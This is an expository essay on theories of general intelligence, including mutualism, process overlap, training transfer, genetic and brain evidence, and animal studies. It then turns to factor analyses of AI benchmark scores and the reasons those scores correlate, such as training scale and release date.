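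Number series tests correlate strongly with pattern puzzles, although one uses numbers and the other shapes. Kovacs and Conway think this is because both require a person to find rules and reject tempting mistakes. In one of their examples, a person must continue the series 2, 4, 8 by choosing from 9, 12, 14 and 20. The obvious next number, 16, is not an option, so the person has to drop the doubling rule and notice that the differences increase by two, which gives 14.

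The theory resembles Thomson's bonds model, but it gives executive processes a special role as a bottleneck. In the simplest case, the chance of solving a verbal problem is

P(correct) = P(meeting the executive demands) × P(meeting the verbal demands).

Because the chances multiply, great skill with words can't make up for losing track of the task. Here are invented figures for four people:

| | Strong verbal skill (0.9) | Weaker verbal skill (0.6) |
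|---|---|---|
| Strong executive processes (0.95) | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Weak executive processes (0.50) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Verbal skill makes a difference of 29 percentage points in the top row but only 15 in the bottom row. People with weak executive processes will often fail verbal and spatial problems for the same reason, so their scores on the two will correlate more strongly. If abilities do correlate less among able people, this would explain why.

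The neuropsychologist John Duncan and colleagues studied this kind of failure by showing people two streams of letters and digits. They had to read aloud the letters in one stream, then stay with it or switch to the other as a sign indicated. Some ignored the sign even though they could repeat the instructions correctly before and after the task. Almost everyone with a fluid reasoning score below the equivalent of IQ 85 did this, but very few people above 100 did.

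Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, also fits the theory. Kovacs and Conway report that simple laboratory tasks, such as reacting quickly to a signal, rarely correlate with IQ above 0.30, while working memory can correlate with it as highly as 0.80. Working memory tasks require people to store information and control their attention at the same time.

On this theory, g results from the overlap between tests rather than causing it. Fluid reasoning matches g so closely because reasoning tests depend heavily on executive processes and relatively little on any particular material.

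A defender of g could reply that a set of processes used in nearly every test is just what Spearman was looking for. The strength of that reply depends on whether the processes vary separately from person to person. Kovacs and Conway point out that different working memory tasks predict partly different portions of fluid reasoning, which suggests that there are several processes. If the processes all varied together, Kovacs and Conway's theory would differ little from one with a single cause.

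### Vocabulary and reasoning over time

If mutualism is right, children with large vocabularies should later improve more in reasoning than children who reason equally well but know fewer words. Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, tested this prediction in 785 people aged 14 to 25. Everyone took a vocabulary test and a test of pattern puzzles, and 566 took both again about a year and a half later.

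The researchers modelled each person's improvement as

gain in reasoning = β × first reasoning score + γ × first vocabulary score,

and used the same equation with the two abilities exchanged. The number γ is the coupling. Mutualism predicts positive coupling in both directions, while Cattell's investment theory predicts it only from reasoning to vocabulary. In a simple single-cause model there is no coupling, because both abilities grow only through g.

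The coupling was positive in both directions, and the mutualism model fitted best even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, then analysed 227 children tested at about 6, 7 and 8 years old. The 2017 study had predicted stronger coupling at younger ages, and the estimates were indeed higher:

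| Coupling | Ages 14–25 | From age 6 to 7 | From age 7 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary to gain in reasoning | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning to gain in vocabulary | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

Only the increases in the first row were clearly larger than chance would produce. The team also simulated 1,000 sets of scores in which growth came from g alone, and their method correctly selected the single-cause model in 999 of them.

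Positive coupling can nevertheless appear when no ability helps another. Suppose nobody's abilities change between two test sessions. Reasoning scores from the two sessions correlate at 0.80, because people have good and bad days, and vocabulary correlates with reasoning at 0.50 in both. If two people get the same reasoning score the first time but one knows more words, that person has probably had a bad day on the reasoning test and will do better next time. With all scores in standard deviations, the expected gain is

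gain in reasoning = −0.27 × first reasoning score + 0.13 × first vocabulary score.

In the table's units, this is a coupling of 0.21, about the same as the figure for ages 14 to 25, so that result is weak evidence for mutualism. The later study is better evidence because its estimates were larger and were corrected for measurement error. But the researchers estimated that error from how well questions within the same test agreed, which misses errors that affect the whole test, such as when someone has a bad day.

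Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026), in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, raise the same kind of objection to a study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren. That study reported that reasoning and associative learning, the ability to form connections between pieces of information, help each other. The three researchers had argued in 2023 that the coupling from the 2017 study might be spurious.

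Sorjonen and colleagues simulated scores with the same correlations and fitted five models to them. The original type of model gave a positive effect of learning on later reasoning (0.29), but the effect in the other direction could have been due to chance. They also ran the analysis backwards in time, which should turn a real positive effect negative, but the effects stayed positive. A model with no direct effects also fitted very well. The Chinese study therefore can't count as support for mutualism, though the reanalysis doesn't refute it either, since all five models fitted and 160 children are too few to separate them reliably.

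Other results are mixed too. In *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement*, Fiedler, Barton and Kipman (2025) tested the same German primary-school children four times. The influence ran mainly from reasoning to mathematics, although the effect of mathematics on reasoning grew slightly over time.

*Beyond Structure and Change*, published in October 2026, reported that in a group of children who were 6 to 11 at the start, those who improved broadly in one year were generally not those who improved broadly in the next. Differences between the children's scores had a strong and stable general factor, but it was only very weakly related to how each child developed. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a fixed general ability drives all growth. However, gains over a single year are hard to measure reliably, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

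A mixture of causes is also possible. In the 2019 study, gains in vocabulary and reasoning still correlated at 0.30 after the researchers allowed for coupling, so something else was affecting both. Hofman (2024), one of the researchers, concluded that coupling is necessary to describe the data but that g could account for some of the remaining correlation.

### Does training spread?

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can train one ability and see whether others improve. Mutualism predicts that they will improve somewhat. In the two-ability example with help of 0.5, training that permanently raised the limit for vocabulary by 6 points would raise vocabulary by 8 and reasoning by 4. With 16 abilities and help of 0.05, a lasting gain of 6 points in one ability would raise each of the others by only 1 point. Mutualism can therefore explain correlations of 0.5 even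 if training one ability has only weak effects on the others, but not if it has no effect on them at all.

Process overlap theory predicts that if training improves an executive process, scores should rise on every test that uses it. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues seemed to find such an effect. They trained people for up to 19 days on the dual n-back, a task that involves comparing each new sound and screen position with those from several steps earlier. People who trained longer improved more on a test of fluid reasoning.

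The effect did not hold up well in later studies. In 2013 Thomas Redick and colleagues gave one group 20 sessions of dual n-back training and another group 20 sessions of visual search. Both groups improved at the task they practised, but the dual n-back group did not improve on the intelligence tests. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme pooled 145 comparisons from studies of working memory training. Training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but they found no convincing evidence of gains in reasoning, reading or arithmetic when the control group also had something to practise.

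Broader programmes have had the same problem. In 2010 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported that 11,430 people who did brain-training exercises online for six weeks got better at the exercises but not at other tests, even closely related ones.

These results count against the idea that a few weeks of practice can raise general ability. They also count against process overlap theory, unless training mostly teaches task-specific tricks and leaves the underlying processes unchanged. Theorists who explain g by a single cause can likewise argue that the training did not change g. The studies rule out the possibility that briefly training one ability in adults strongly improves others, but mutualism is mainly about how abilities develop over years in children.

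School lasts much longer than any training study. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. An earlier study by Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary suggests that these gains may not be in g. They compared the test scores of 1,091 Scots at age 11 and at about 70, and a model in which education improved particular skills directly fitted the data best.

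The rise in test scores between generations, called the Flynn effect, has also been uneven. Kovacs and Conway cite gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of fluid reasoning, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. A rise in a single general ability should have improved all of these scores. Mutualism doesn't easily explain the pattern either, because large gains in reasoning should have lifted vocabulary as well.

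### Shared genetic influences

Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. The method also works for two abilities at once. Suppose one twin's vocabulary correlates with the other twin's reasoning at 0.40 in identical pairs and 0.22 in fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives 0.36 as the genetic part of the correlation between the abilities. If both abilities have a heritability of 0.60, their genetic correlation is 0.36/0.60, or 0.60, which means many of the genetic differences that affect one also affect the other.

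Twin and family studies put the heritability of general ability at between 50% and 80%. A meta-analysis by Francesca Procopio and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *Specific cognitive abilities are highly heritable*, found that specific abilities are about as heritable as g, with an average of 56%. Removing what the specific abilities had in common with g only reduced the average to 53%. Genes therefore contribute to people's particular strengths as well as to their general level.

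Researchers can now also look for shared influences in DNA. A genome-wide association study checks whether a very large number of small genetic differences are related to a trait. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2020) combined such data for seven cognitive tests, with between 11,263 and 331,679 people per test. A genetic general factor explained an average of 58.4% of the genetic variance in the tests, ranging from 9% for one test to 95% for another.

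One factor is not enough to describe these genetic correlations. Wootton, Shadrin and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function*, analysed 12 tests from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged 0.49, so the positive manifold appears in genetic data too. But a single-factor model had a fit index of only 0.71, where 1 is the maximum and about 0.95 is good. A model with three correlated factors reached 0.96. Two of these factors covered different kinds of reasoning, and the third covered reaction time.

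The three factors correlated at 0.65, 0.37 and 0.29. A second-order general factor with loadings of 0.91, 0.71 and 0.41 would reproduce these correlations exactly, but this doesn't test g, because one factor can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) have since divided the genetics of test performance into reaction time, fluid reasoning and crystallised knowledge, partly because earlier research on mental illness had treated cognitive ability as a single trait.

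Mutualism predicts shared genetic influence on different abilities, just as a single common cause does. Suppose some genes affect only the limit for vocabulary and others affect only the limit for reasoning. If the two abilities help each other grow, each set of genes ends up affecting both. When the strength of this help is 0.5, the genetic correlation is 0.8, even though no gene directly affects both limits. Process overlap theory can explain genetic correlations through genes that affect executive processes. Genetic studies rule out a theory in which abilities have entirely separate genetic influences throughout development, and they make it unlikely that one genetic factor explains everything.

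### A brain network for demanding tasks

Certain areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, which Duncan calls the multiple-demand system, become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. In early studies, researchers often averaged scans from several people, which could make separate areas seem to overlap. In 2013, Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher avoided this problem by analysing each person's brain separately. They found that the same areas were active within individuals across seven tasks, including mental arithmetic and memory for words and positions.

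Damage to these areas also impairs reasoning more than damage elsewhere does. In a 2010 study of patients with brain injuries, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues estimated that damage in these areas was associated with a loss of 6.5 points of fluid IQ, while the same amount of damage in the rest of the brain was associated with a loss of only 1 point. Damage to each of the regions they studied contributed separately to the loss. Frontal damage often leaves vocabulary and general knowledge largely intact, as it did in some of Hebb's patients.

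Process overlap theory fits these findings well, since it requires several processes that are shared across different kinds of material. The findings are harder to reconcile with a general ability that people use equally for everything, because damage to it should impair vocabulary too. Mutualism can explain why vocabulary survives, since reasoning may have helped a person learn words in childhood without being necessary for recalling them now.

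To explain g, the frontal and parietal network would have to work better in some people than in others, and these differences would have to account for the correlations between tests. A network that everyone uses does not necessarily explain why people differ. Normal colour vision, for example, explains almost none of the differences in scores on Kovacs and Conway's puzzle with coloured triangles, even though people use it to solve the puzzle.

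Attempts to find g itself in the brain have been less successful. The brain areas associated with g depend on which test battery is used, even though the general factors from broad batteries are almost identical. The condition of the brain's white matter, the fibres that connect its regions, is one of the better candidates for a general cause, but Kovacs and Conway report that it explains only about 10% of the variance in g.

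### The search for g in other species

Researchers have also looked for a general factor in animals, which have no schooling or language that could make different skills correlate. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way through water and learning to avoid something unpleasant. The scores all correlated positively, and the first principal component explained 38% of the variance.

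With five tasks, a first component that explains 38% of the variance corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.22, roughly half the average in human batteries. The 38% seems close to the usual human figure because short batteries inflate the first component's share of the variance.

In 2016, Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams tested 68 border collies on getting round barriers, following a pointing hand and choosing the larger amount of food. A general factor explained 17% of the variance. The battery contained only three kinds of task, and several of the measures were times, so a dog that was simply eager or fast could have done well on many of them.

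Results for apes are no more consistent. In 2010 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a wide range of tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children and found no single general factor in either group. In 2014 William Hopkins and colleagues tested 99 chimpanzees on a similar set of tasks and reported a general component, which was partly heritable. A general factor is well established in humans, so its absence in the two-year-olds suggests that the result depends heavily on age and on the choice of tests.

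The best summary of the evidence is a 2020 meta-analysis by Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues, who collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on cognitive tasks and found an average of 0.185. In a battery of four tasks, correlations of that size would give a first component that explains 39% of the variance, which researchers could easily mistake for a strong general factor. Poor reliability probably lowers the correlations, since in many studies each animal does each task only once, while differences in hunger, fear or activity could raise them. Animals may have a weak general factor, but researchers will need larger batteries and repeated tests to find out whether it reflects ability.

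## Factor analyses of AI benchmark scores, 2023 to 2026

Spearman's method needs only a table of scores, so researchers can apply it to AI models as they have to schoolboys and border collies. Each row is a model, and each column is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score models. Researchers then calculate the correlations between columns and extract factors in the usual way.

Most of these studies concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions or write code. "General capability factor" is a better name than g for the first factor in their scores, because calling it g would assume that it is the same thing as in people.

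Models and benchmarks are imperfect substitutes for people and tests. Psychologists usually design a battery to cover several abilities, whereas benchmark builders choose tasks ad hoc to rank models, according to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field. The models are also not a random sample. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that companies may release only the models that did well in their own tests, and that the population of models changes much faster than human abilities do.

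### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 early language models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of tests. Andrew Conway, who had proposed process overlap theory with Kristof Kovacs, was on the team.

The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, a little above the usual human figure. The team found three factors. Comprehension, which included summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage, explained 33% of the variance. Language modelling, or predicting the next word, explained 31%, and reasoning explained 17%. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was only 0.22, which could be due to chance.

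Burnell and colleagues found three positively correlated factors and concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic". A general factor could still exist above the three, as it could above Thurstone's primary abilities. A second-order factor with loadings of 1.00 on comprehension, 0.51 on reasoning and 0.43 on language modelling would reproduce the correlations. This isn't evidence that such a factor exists, just as it wasn't for the three genetic factors in the UK Biobank data.

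Part of the separation probably comes from how developers trained the models. Models that had been through instruction tuning (extra training in following requests) tended to score higher on reasoning (r = 0.44) and lower on language modelling (r = −0.50), so this technique may have pushed the two abilities in opposite directions.

The three-factor model fitted poorly, with a fit index of 0.70. A second analysis with a method better suited to small samples gave similar factors. Still, 29 models are very few, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere.

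Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the results of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Many were slight variations of one another. They used a clustering program to cut the list to 2,680, then removed one duplicate and 264 models that had since disappeared from the site, which left 2,415. Finally, they dropped models that had very similar names and the same number of parameters, the values a model learns in training, which left 591.

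The study used 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from the CHC model, with three tests each for fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects. The longest test, HellaSwag, has 10,042 questions in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene.

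All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The model with the four expected group factors failed because it gave two of them a negative residual variance, which is impossible. A single-factor model didn't fit well either. Ilić and Gignac then chose a bifactor model with a general factor and one group factor that combined knowledge and reading. They also had to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and its highest loading, 0.96, was on a mathematics test. Because they arrived at this model after others had failed, it needs checking on new data.

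The correlations show why the four CHC categories did not work. The lowest, 0.35, was between two tests made from the same pool of elementary mathematics questions, one classed as fluid reasoning and the other as quantitative knowledge. Correcting for measurement error raises it only to 0.44. A test of medical and health knowledge, however, correlated at 0.94 with a reading test on European history. A psychologist's guess about which ability a question requires may therefore be a poor guide to how models' scores vary.

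The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and scores rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters. The group factor for knowledge and reading correlated with parameters at only 0.11.

A 2023 preprint by Ilić reported that a general factor explained 85% of the variance in a different dataset. That figure is sometimes mistakenly cited for the 591 models, for example in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026).

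### Larger and newer samples

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and reported eight separate skills, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. Surprisingly, a test of paraphrases from the news fell under the same skill as a test on legal contracts, while two sets of factual questions fell under different skills.

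Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from a single benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. One task is to detect sarcasm, and another is to name the shape that a piece of code would draw. He used rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two tasks and ignore the size of the gaps between their scores. The correlations averaged 0.64, or 0.48 after he removed the influence of model size. He extracted five factors, and the first accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared.

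*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to individual questions from six benchmarks, given by more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. The team compared six possible structures and preferred a bifactor model, with one general factor and a further factor for each benchmark. A more flexible version, in which the benchmark factors could correlate, fitted slightly better but was much worse at predicting answers the team had held back, apparently because it had fitted noise. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary bifactor model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

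A statistical model with six unrelated benchmark factors and no general factor also reached 0.95. The general factor therefore adds little to predictions of single answers, and the evidence for it comes from the correlations between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues also estimated each AI model's score on the general factor. The resulting ranking was broadly similar to the leaderboard (a rank correlation of 0.86), but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% on the general factor.

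*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The researchers suspected that such benchmarks miss more basic abilities, so they built their own, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use with people. The first is a version of Raven's pattern puzzles. In the second, a model has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it has ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning.

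Ten models took these tests, and their combined scores correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, about what one would expect if the same general capability factor affected both. But scores on the pattern puzzles, a standard measure of g in people, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09 when the puzzles were shown as images. With only ten models, chance could produce that figure even if the true correlation were 0.5, so it is a hint at most. It fits another finding by Haznitrama and colleagues, that the models generally did better on text versions of the tests than on images, whereas people did much better on the image version of the puzzles (81% correct, compared with about 44% for text).

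*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), the newest study, includes four benchmarks that imitate paid work or the use of software tools. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The four work and tool-use benchmarks correlated with academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

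| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Mean correlation | Factors | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three, correlated | 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | One general, one group | 65.6% (general factor) |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | – | Eight, uncorrelated | About 85% (all eight) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 (ranks) | Five | 72% of shared variance (first factor) |
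| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | – | One general, six for single benchmarks | – |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | One | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 0.79 (ranks) | One | 79% (first component) |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133, mostly incomplete | – | Two | 78 to 90% (first component, complete subsets) |
| Epoch AI | Varies by pair | 17 | 0.73 (median, ranks) | – | – |

### One factor or eight?

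The correlations in these studies are all fairly high, but the number of factors ranges from one to eight. Much of this variation comes from differences in the rules for deciding when to stop extracting factors.

Maimon and colleagues relied partly on Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than a single average test. In a small sample, factors can easily pass this threshold by chance. With 60 models and 44 tasks, even random scores would give a first factor about three times the threshold. The team also made the eight factors uncorrelated by design, as Guilford had done with his abilities, so no general factor could appear above them. They do not claim that eight is the only correct number.

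Parallel analysis is stricter, because it keeps only factors larger than those in random data of the same shape. In Zhu's scores, the first factor had 9.53 times the variance of a single benchmark, compared with 1.79 times in random data. The second had 0.91 times, compared with 1.57, so only the first passed.

Another approach is to hide some scores and test how many factors predict them best. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this with 84 models and found that two factors worked best. Their final method also used two factors, and its predictions were typically off by 4.6 percentage points. The first factor was overall strength. The second separated kinds of task, with coding and long documents towards one end and competition mathematics and web searches towards the other.

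Zhu ran a similar test on the four work benchmarks. The average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variance in the benchmark left out, and three factors predicted 81%. The smaller factors therefore seem to contain some real information, although none was large enough to pass the parallel analysis. The three factors' small advantage disappeared with another family of prediction methods, which were less accurate overall. The most plausible interpretation of these studies together is that there is one large factor and several small ones that are hard to identify.

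### Percentages of different things

The percentages in the table are not all comparable, because a factor's share of the common variance is always larger than its share of the total variance. Common variance leaves out whatever is peculiar to one benchmark. If a researcher extracts only one factor, that factor explains 100% of the common variance by definition. Kearns's 72% is a share of the common variance, so it should not be compared with the human figure of 40 to 50%, which is a share of the total.

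Even the scale of the scores matters. Kearns repeated his analysis after converting each score with the formula

new score = log[(score − c) / (1 − score)],

where c is the score one would get by guessing. With five answer options, c is 0.2. A rise from 60% to 70% then counts as 0.51, and a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.85. This makes sense, because the last few questions on a benchmark are often the hardest. After the conversion, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 72% to 41%, and the next two factors had 37% and 14%.

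When Zhu used a similar conversion, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%, so we cannot conclude that the large first factor was an illusion. This share also depends on how the researcher rotates the factors, as it did in Thurstone's work. The average correlation between benchmarks is a safer basis for comparison, because it does not require the researcher to choose how many factors to use or how to rotate them.

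### Copies, narrow batteries, long tests and gaps

Near-duplicate models can change the correlations between skills. Suppose a sample has four models: one good at both mathematics and reading, one bad at both, one good only at mathematics, and one good only at reading. The correlation between the two skills is zero. If people then publish nine near-copies of the model that is good at both, the correlation rises to 0.41. Nine near-copies of the mathematics specialist would instead lower it to −0.41.

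Copies can therefore distort the result in either direction. Ilić and Gignac got very similar results from their samples of 591, 1,599 and 2,415 models, so duplicates probably did not create their general factor. However, they judged similarity largely by name, and models with different names may still be adaptations of the same original. Zhu's data had several rows for some models, one for each setting of how long the model reasons before answering. Keeping one row per model raised the first factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 90.2%.

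Duplicates also make results look more certain than they are, a problem Hardy and colleagues call pseudo-replication. Thousands of entries on a leaderboard may descend from a small number of original models. Spearman made a similar mistake in 1904 when he treated nine correlations from the same 24 children as independent.

Tests in a narrow battery correlate more strongly because they resemble one another. The 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used included no spatial tasks, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test counted three times. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated their general factor, but they point out that the verbal tests in the Wechsler scales, which are also fairly similar, correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. Narrowness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between models and people.

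Very long tests also contribute to the higher correlations among language models' scores. Half of the 12 tests had more than about 300 questions, far more than a person could answer without getting tired, and their median reliability was 0.97. Tests for people are less reliable. If their reliability is 0.80, correcting for measurement error raises a typical human correlation from 0.48 to 0.60, but raises the correlation for language models only from 0.73 to 0.75. The gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15, so measurement error could explain about two-fifths of it.

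The six shortest tests, with roughly 30 to 50 questions each, support this. They correlated at 0.63 on average, below 0.73 but still above the human figure. Ilić and Gignac had also removed some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test. This is normal practice, but as with Terman's scale, it makes the remaining questions correlate more strongly with each other.

Missing scores are a bigger problem in collections of newer models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cover 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the 11,172 possible scores are available. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and older models rarely have scores on newer ones. Researchers can look for groups of models that all have scores on the same benchmarks, but these groups are small. The first component explained 90% of the variance both for 42 models with complete scores on four benchmarks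 and for only six models with complete scores on thirteen.

The second result means much less than it seems to. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026), a theoretical paper on what benchmarks can detect, notes that n models can reveal at most n − 1 dimensions. Six models can therefore differ in at most five independent ways, so the first component would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were random, and usually much more. Small sets of benchmarks have the same weakness, which is one reason to be cautious about the 90% that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports for five benchmarks.

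Epoch AI correlates each pair of benchmarks using the models scored on both, with a minimum of five. Two unrelated rankings of five models would correlate at 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so a single correlation in its matrix can be far off. The median over many pairs is more dependable, but the range of release dates can still bias it. One benchmark covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for disagreement.

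### Why a higher percentage doesn't mean a more general machine

A general factor explains 65% or 75% of the variance in models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people's. The percentages for models depend on how widely the models vary in overall level as well as on how uneven each one's abilities are, so the higher figures don't necessarily mean that machines have a more general kind of intelligence.

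Suppose every benchmark score is the sum of a model's overall level and a part that is specific to the benchmark. If the specific parts are unrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

r = V / (V + 1),

where V is the variance of the overall levels. If V is 1, the correlation is 0.5, much as in people. Now add some very weak models and some very strong ones, so that the standard deviation of the overall levels doubles. V becomes 4, and the correlation rises to 0.8. The models are as uneven as before, with the same strengths and weaknesses relative to their own average, and none of them can do anything new.

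Samples of AI models often span a wide range of ability, which raises the correlations between tests. The models in Ilić and Gignac's sample ranged from about 100 million to more than 80 billion parameters, and the weakest scored close to chance on many tests. Testing six-year-olds and adults together would raise the correlations between human tests in the same way. A fairer comparison would use models of similar overall strength, but the sample would then be small and the correlations would probably drop, as they do in a selective school.

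The percentage also leaves out anything the benchmarks do not cover. The language models in that study worked only with text, so all of them would have scored zero on a test of mental rotation from pictures. Adding ten such tests to the battery would not change the strength of the general factor, although it would reveal ten tasks that none of the models could do.

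## Why AI benchmark scores rise together

An AI model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, but the correlations alone cannot show why. The likely causes are the scale of training, the training text, the models' release dates, tuning to known benchmarks, and companies' efforts to improve everything at once, and several may operate together. AI researchers can investigate causes more directly than psychologists can, because they can often look up how a model was made, and they can train it further to see which scores change.

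### Scale of training

For years, companies improved language models mainly by making them bigger. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed 77 models on benchmarks that included general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

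The models came from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer builds in much the same way at different sizes. Within a family, the scores followed a simple rule:

score on the first component = a + b × log(training compute).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. Because of the logarithm, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. The numbers a and b differ between families, since some developers achieve higher scores with the same compute.

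The rule explained over 90% of the variance within families. A high figure is easy to reach here because a family often has only three to five sizes, and a short rising series usually lies close to a straight line. Still, comparing a small and a large model from the same family is close to an experiment on scale, and the large one generally has the higher weighted average across all the benchmarks. This is good evidence that scale is a common cause of the benchmark scores.

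Kearns later tested how much of the correlation it accounts for. In his data, the number of parameters explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in each task. If it explains 31% in each of two tasks that correlate at 0.64, removing its influence leaves a correlation of

(0.64 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.48,

which is the average he found after adjusting for size. So three-quarters of the average correlation remained. Parameter counts leave out the amount of training text, however, and a better measure of scale might have removed more.

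Kearns nevertheless concluded that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for scale, partly because the dominant factor disappeared in his preferred statistical model. Unlike the ordinary model, his included size and used converted scores. Converting the scores was enough on its own to break up the dominant factor, and adding size then changed the shares of the three largest factors by no more than about one percentage point.

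### Shared training text

Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Only differences between models can make their scores correlate, so the text they share cannot explain the correlation. A developer with more or better text will probably improve many scores at once, because internet text mixes mathematics, political argument and historical facts.

Training on specialised text can instead make scores diverge. Ruan and colleagues included model families trained mainly on computer code, and their third principal component mostly reflected programming ability. But the amount of text is part of training compute, so researchers can't separate the effect of more text from the effect of scale using benchmark scores alone.

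### Release date

Two benchmarks can correlate simply because newer models do better on both. Suppose this shared trend gives scores on each benchmark a standard deviation of 15 points, and unrelated differences between models add a standard deviation of 5. The correlation is then

15² / (15² + 5²) = 225 / 250 = 0.9.

Scores on different benchmarks correlate because they all rise over time, as did the weight of Stephen Jay Gould's pet turtle and the price of Swiss cheese. Among models released on the same date, the trend is the same for all of them and the correlation is zero.

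David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to remove this effect in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, published in April 2026. He collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to models released in December 2025. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, and most came from the developers' own reports. Eight benchmarks had enough scores to compare, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

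Krakauer's main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks: MMLU (the large multiple-choice exam), school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component explained 90% of the variance. To remove the effect of release date, he then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date explained from 47% of the variance in scores (school arithmetic) to 72% (graduate science). The first component still explained 77% of the remaining variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71.

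Zhu ran a similar analysis on 96 newer model configurations, using release date because companies rarely publish the size of their leading models. Release date explained about half the variance in the first factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty was large, with a 95% interval for the drop of −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per model, the share fell from 90.2% to about 66%. Parallel analysis still found a single factor after the main adjustment.

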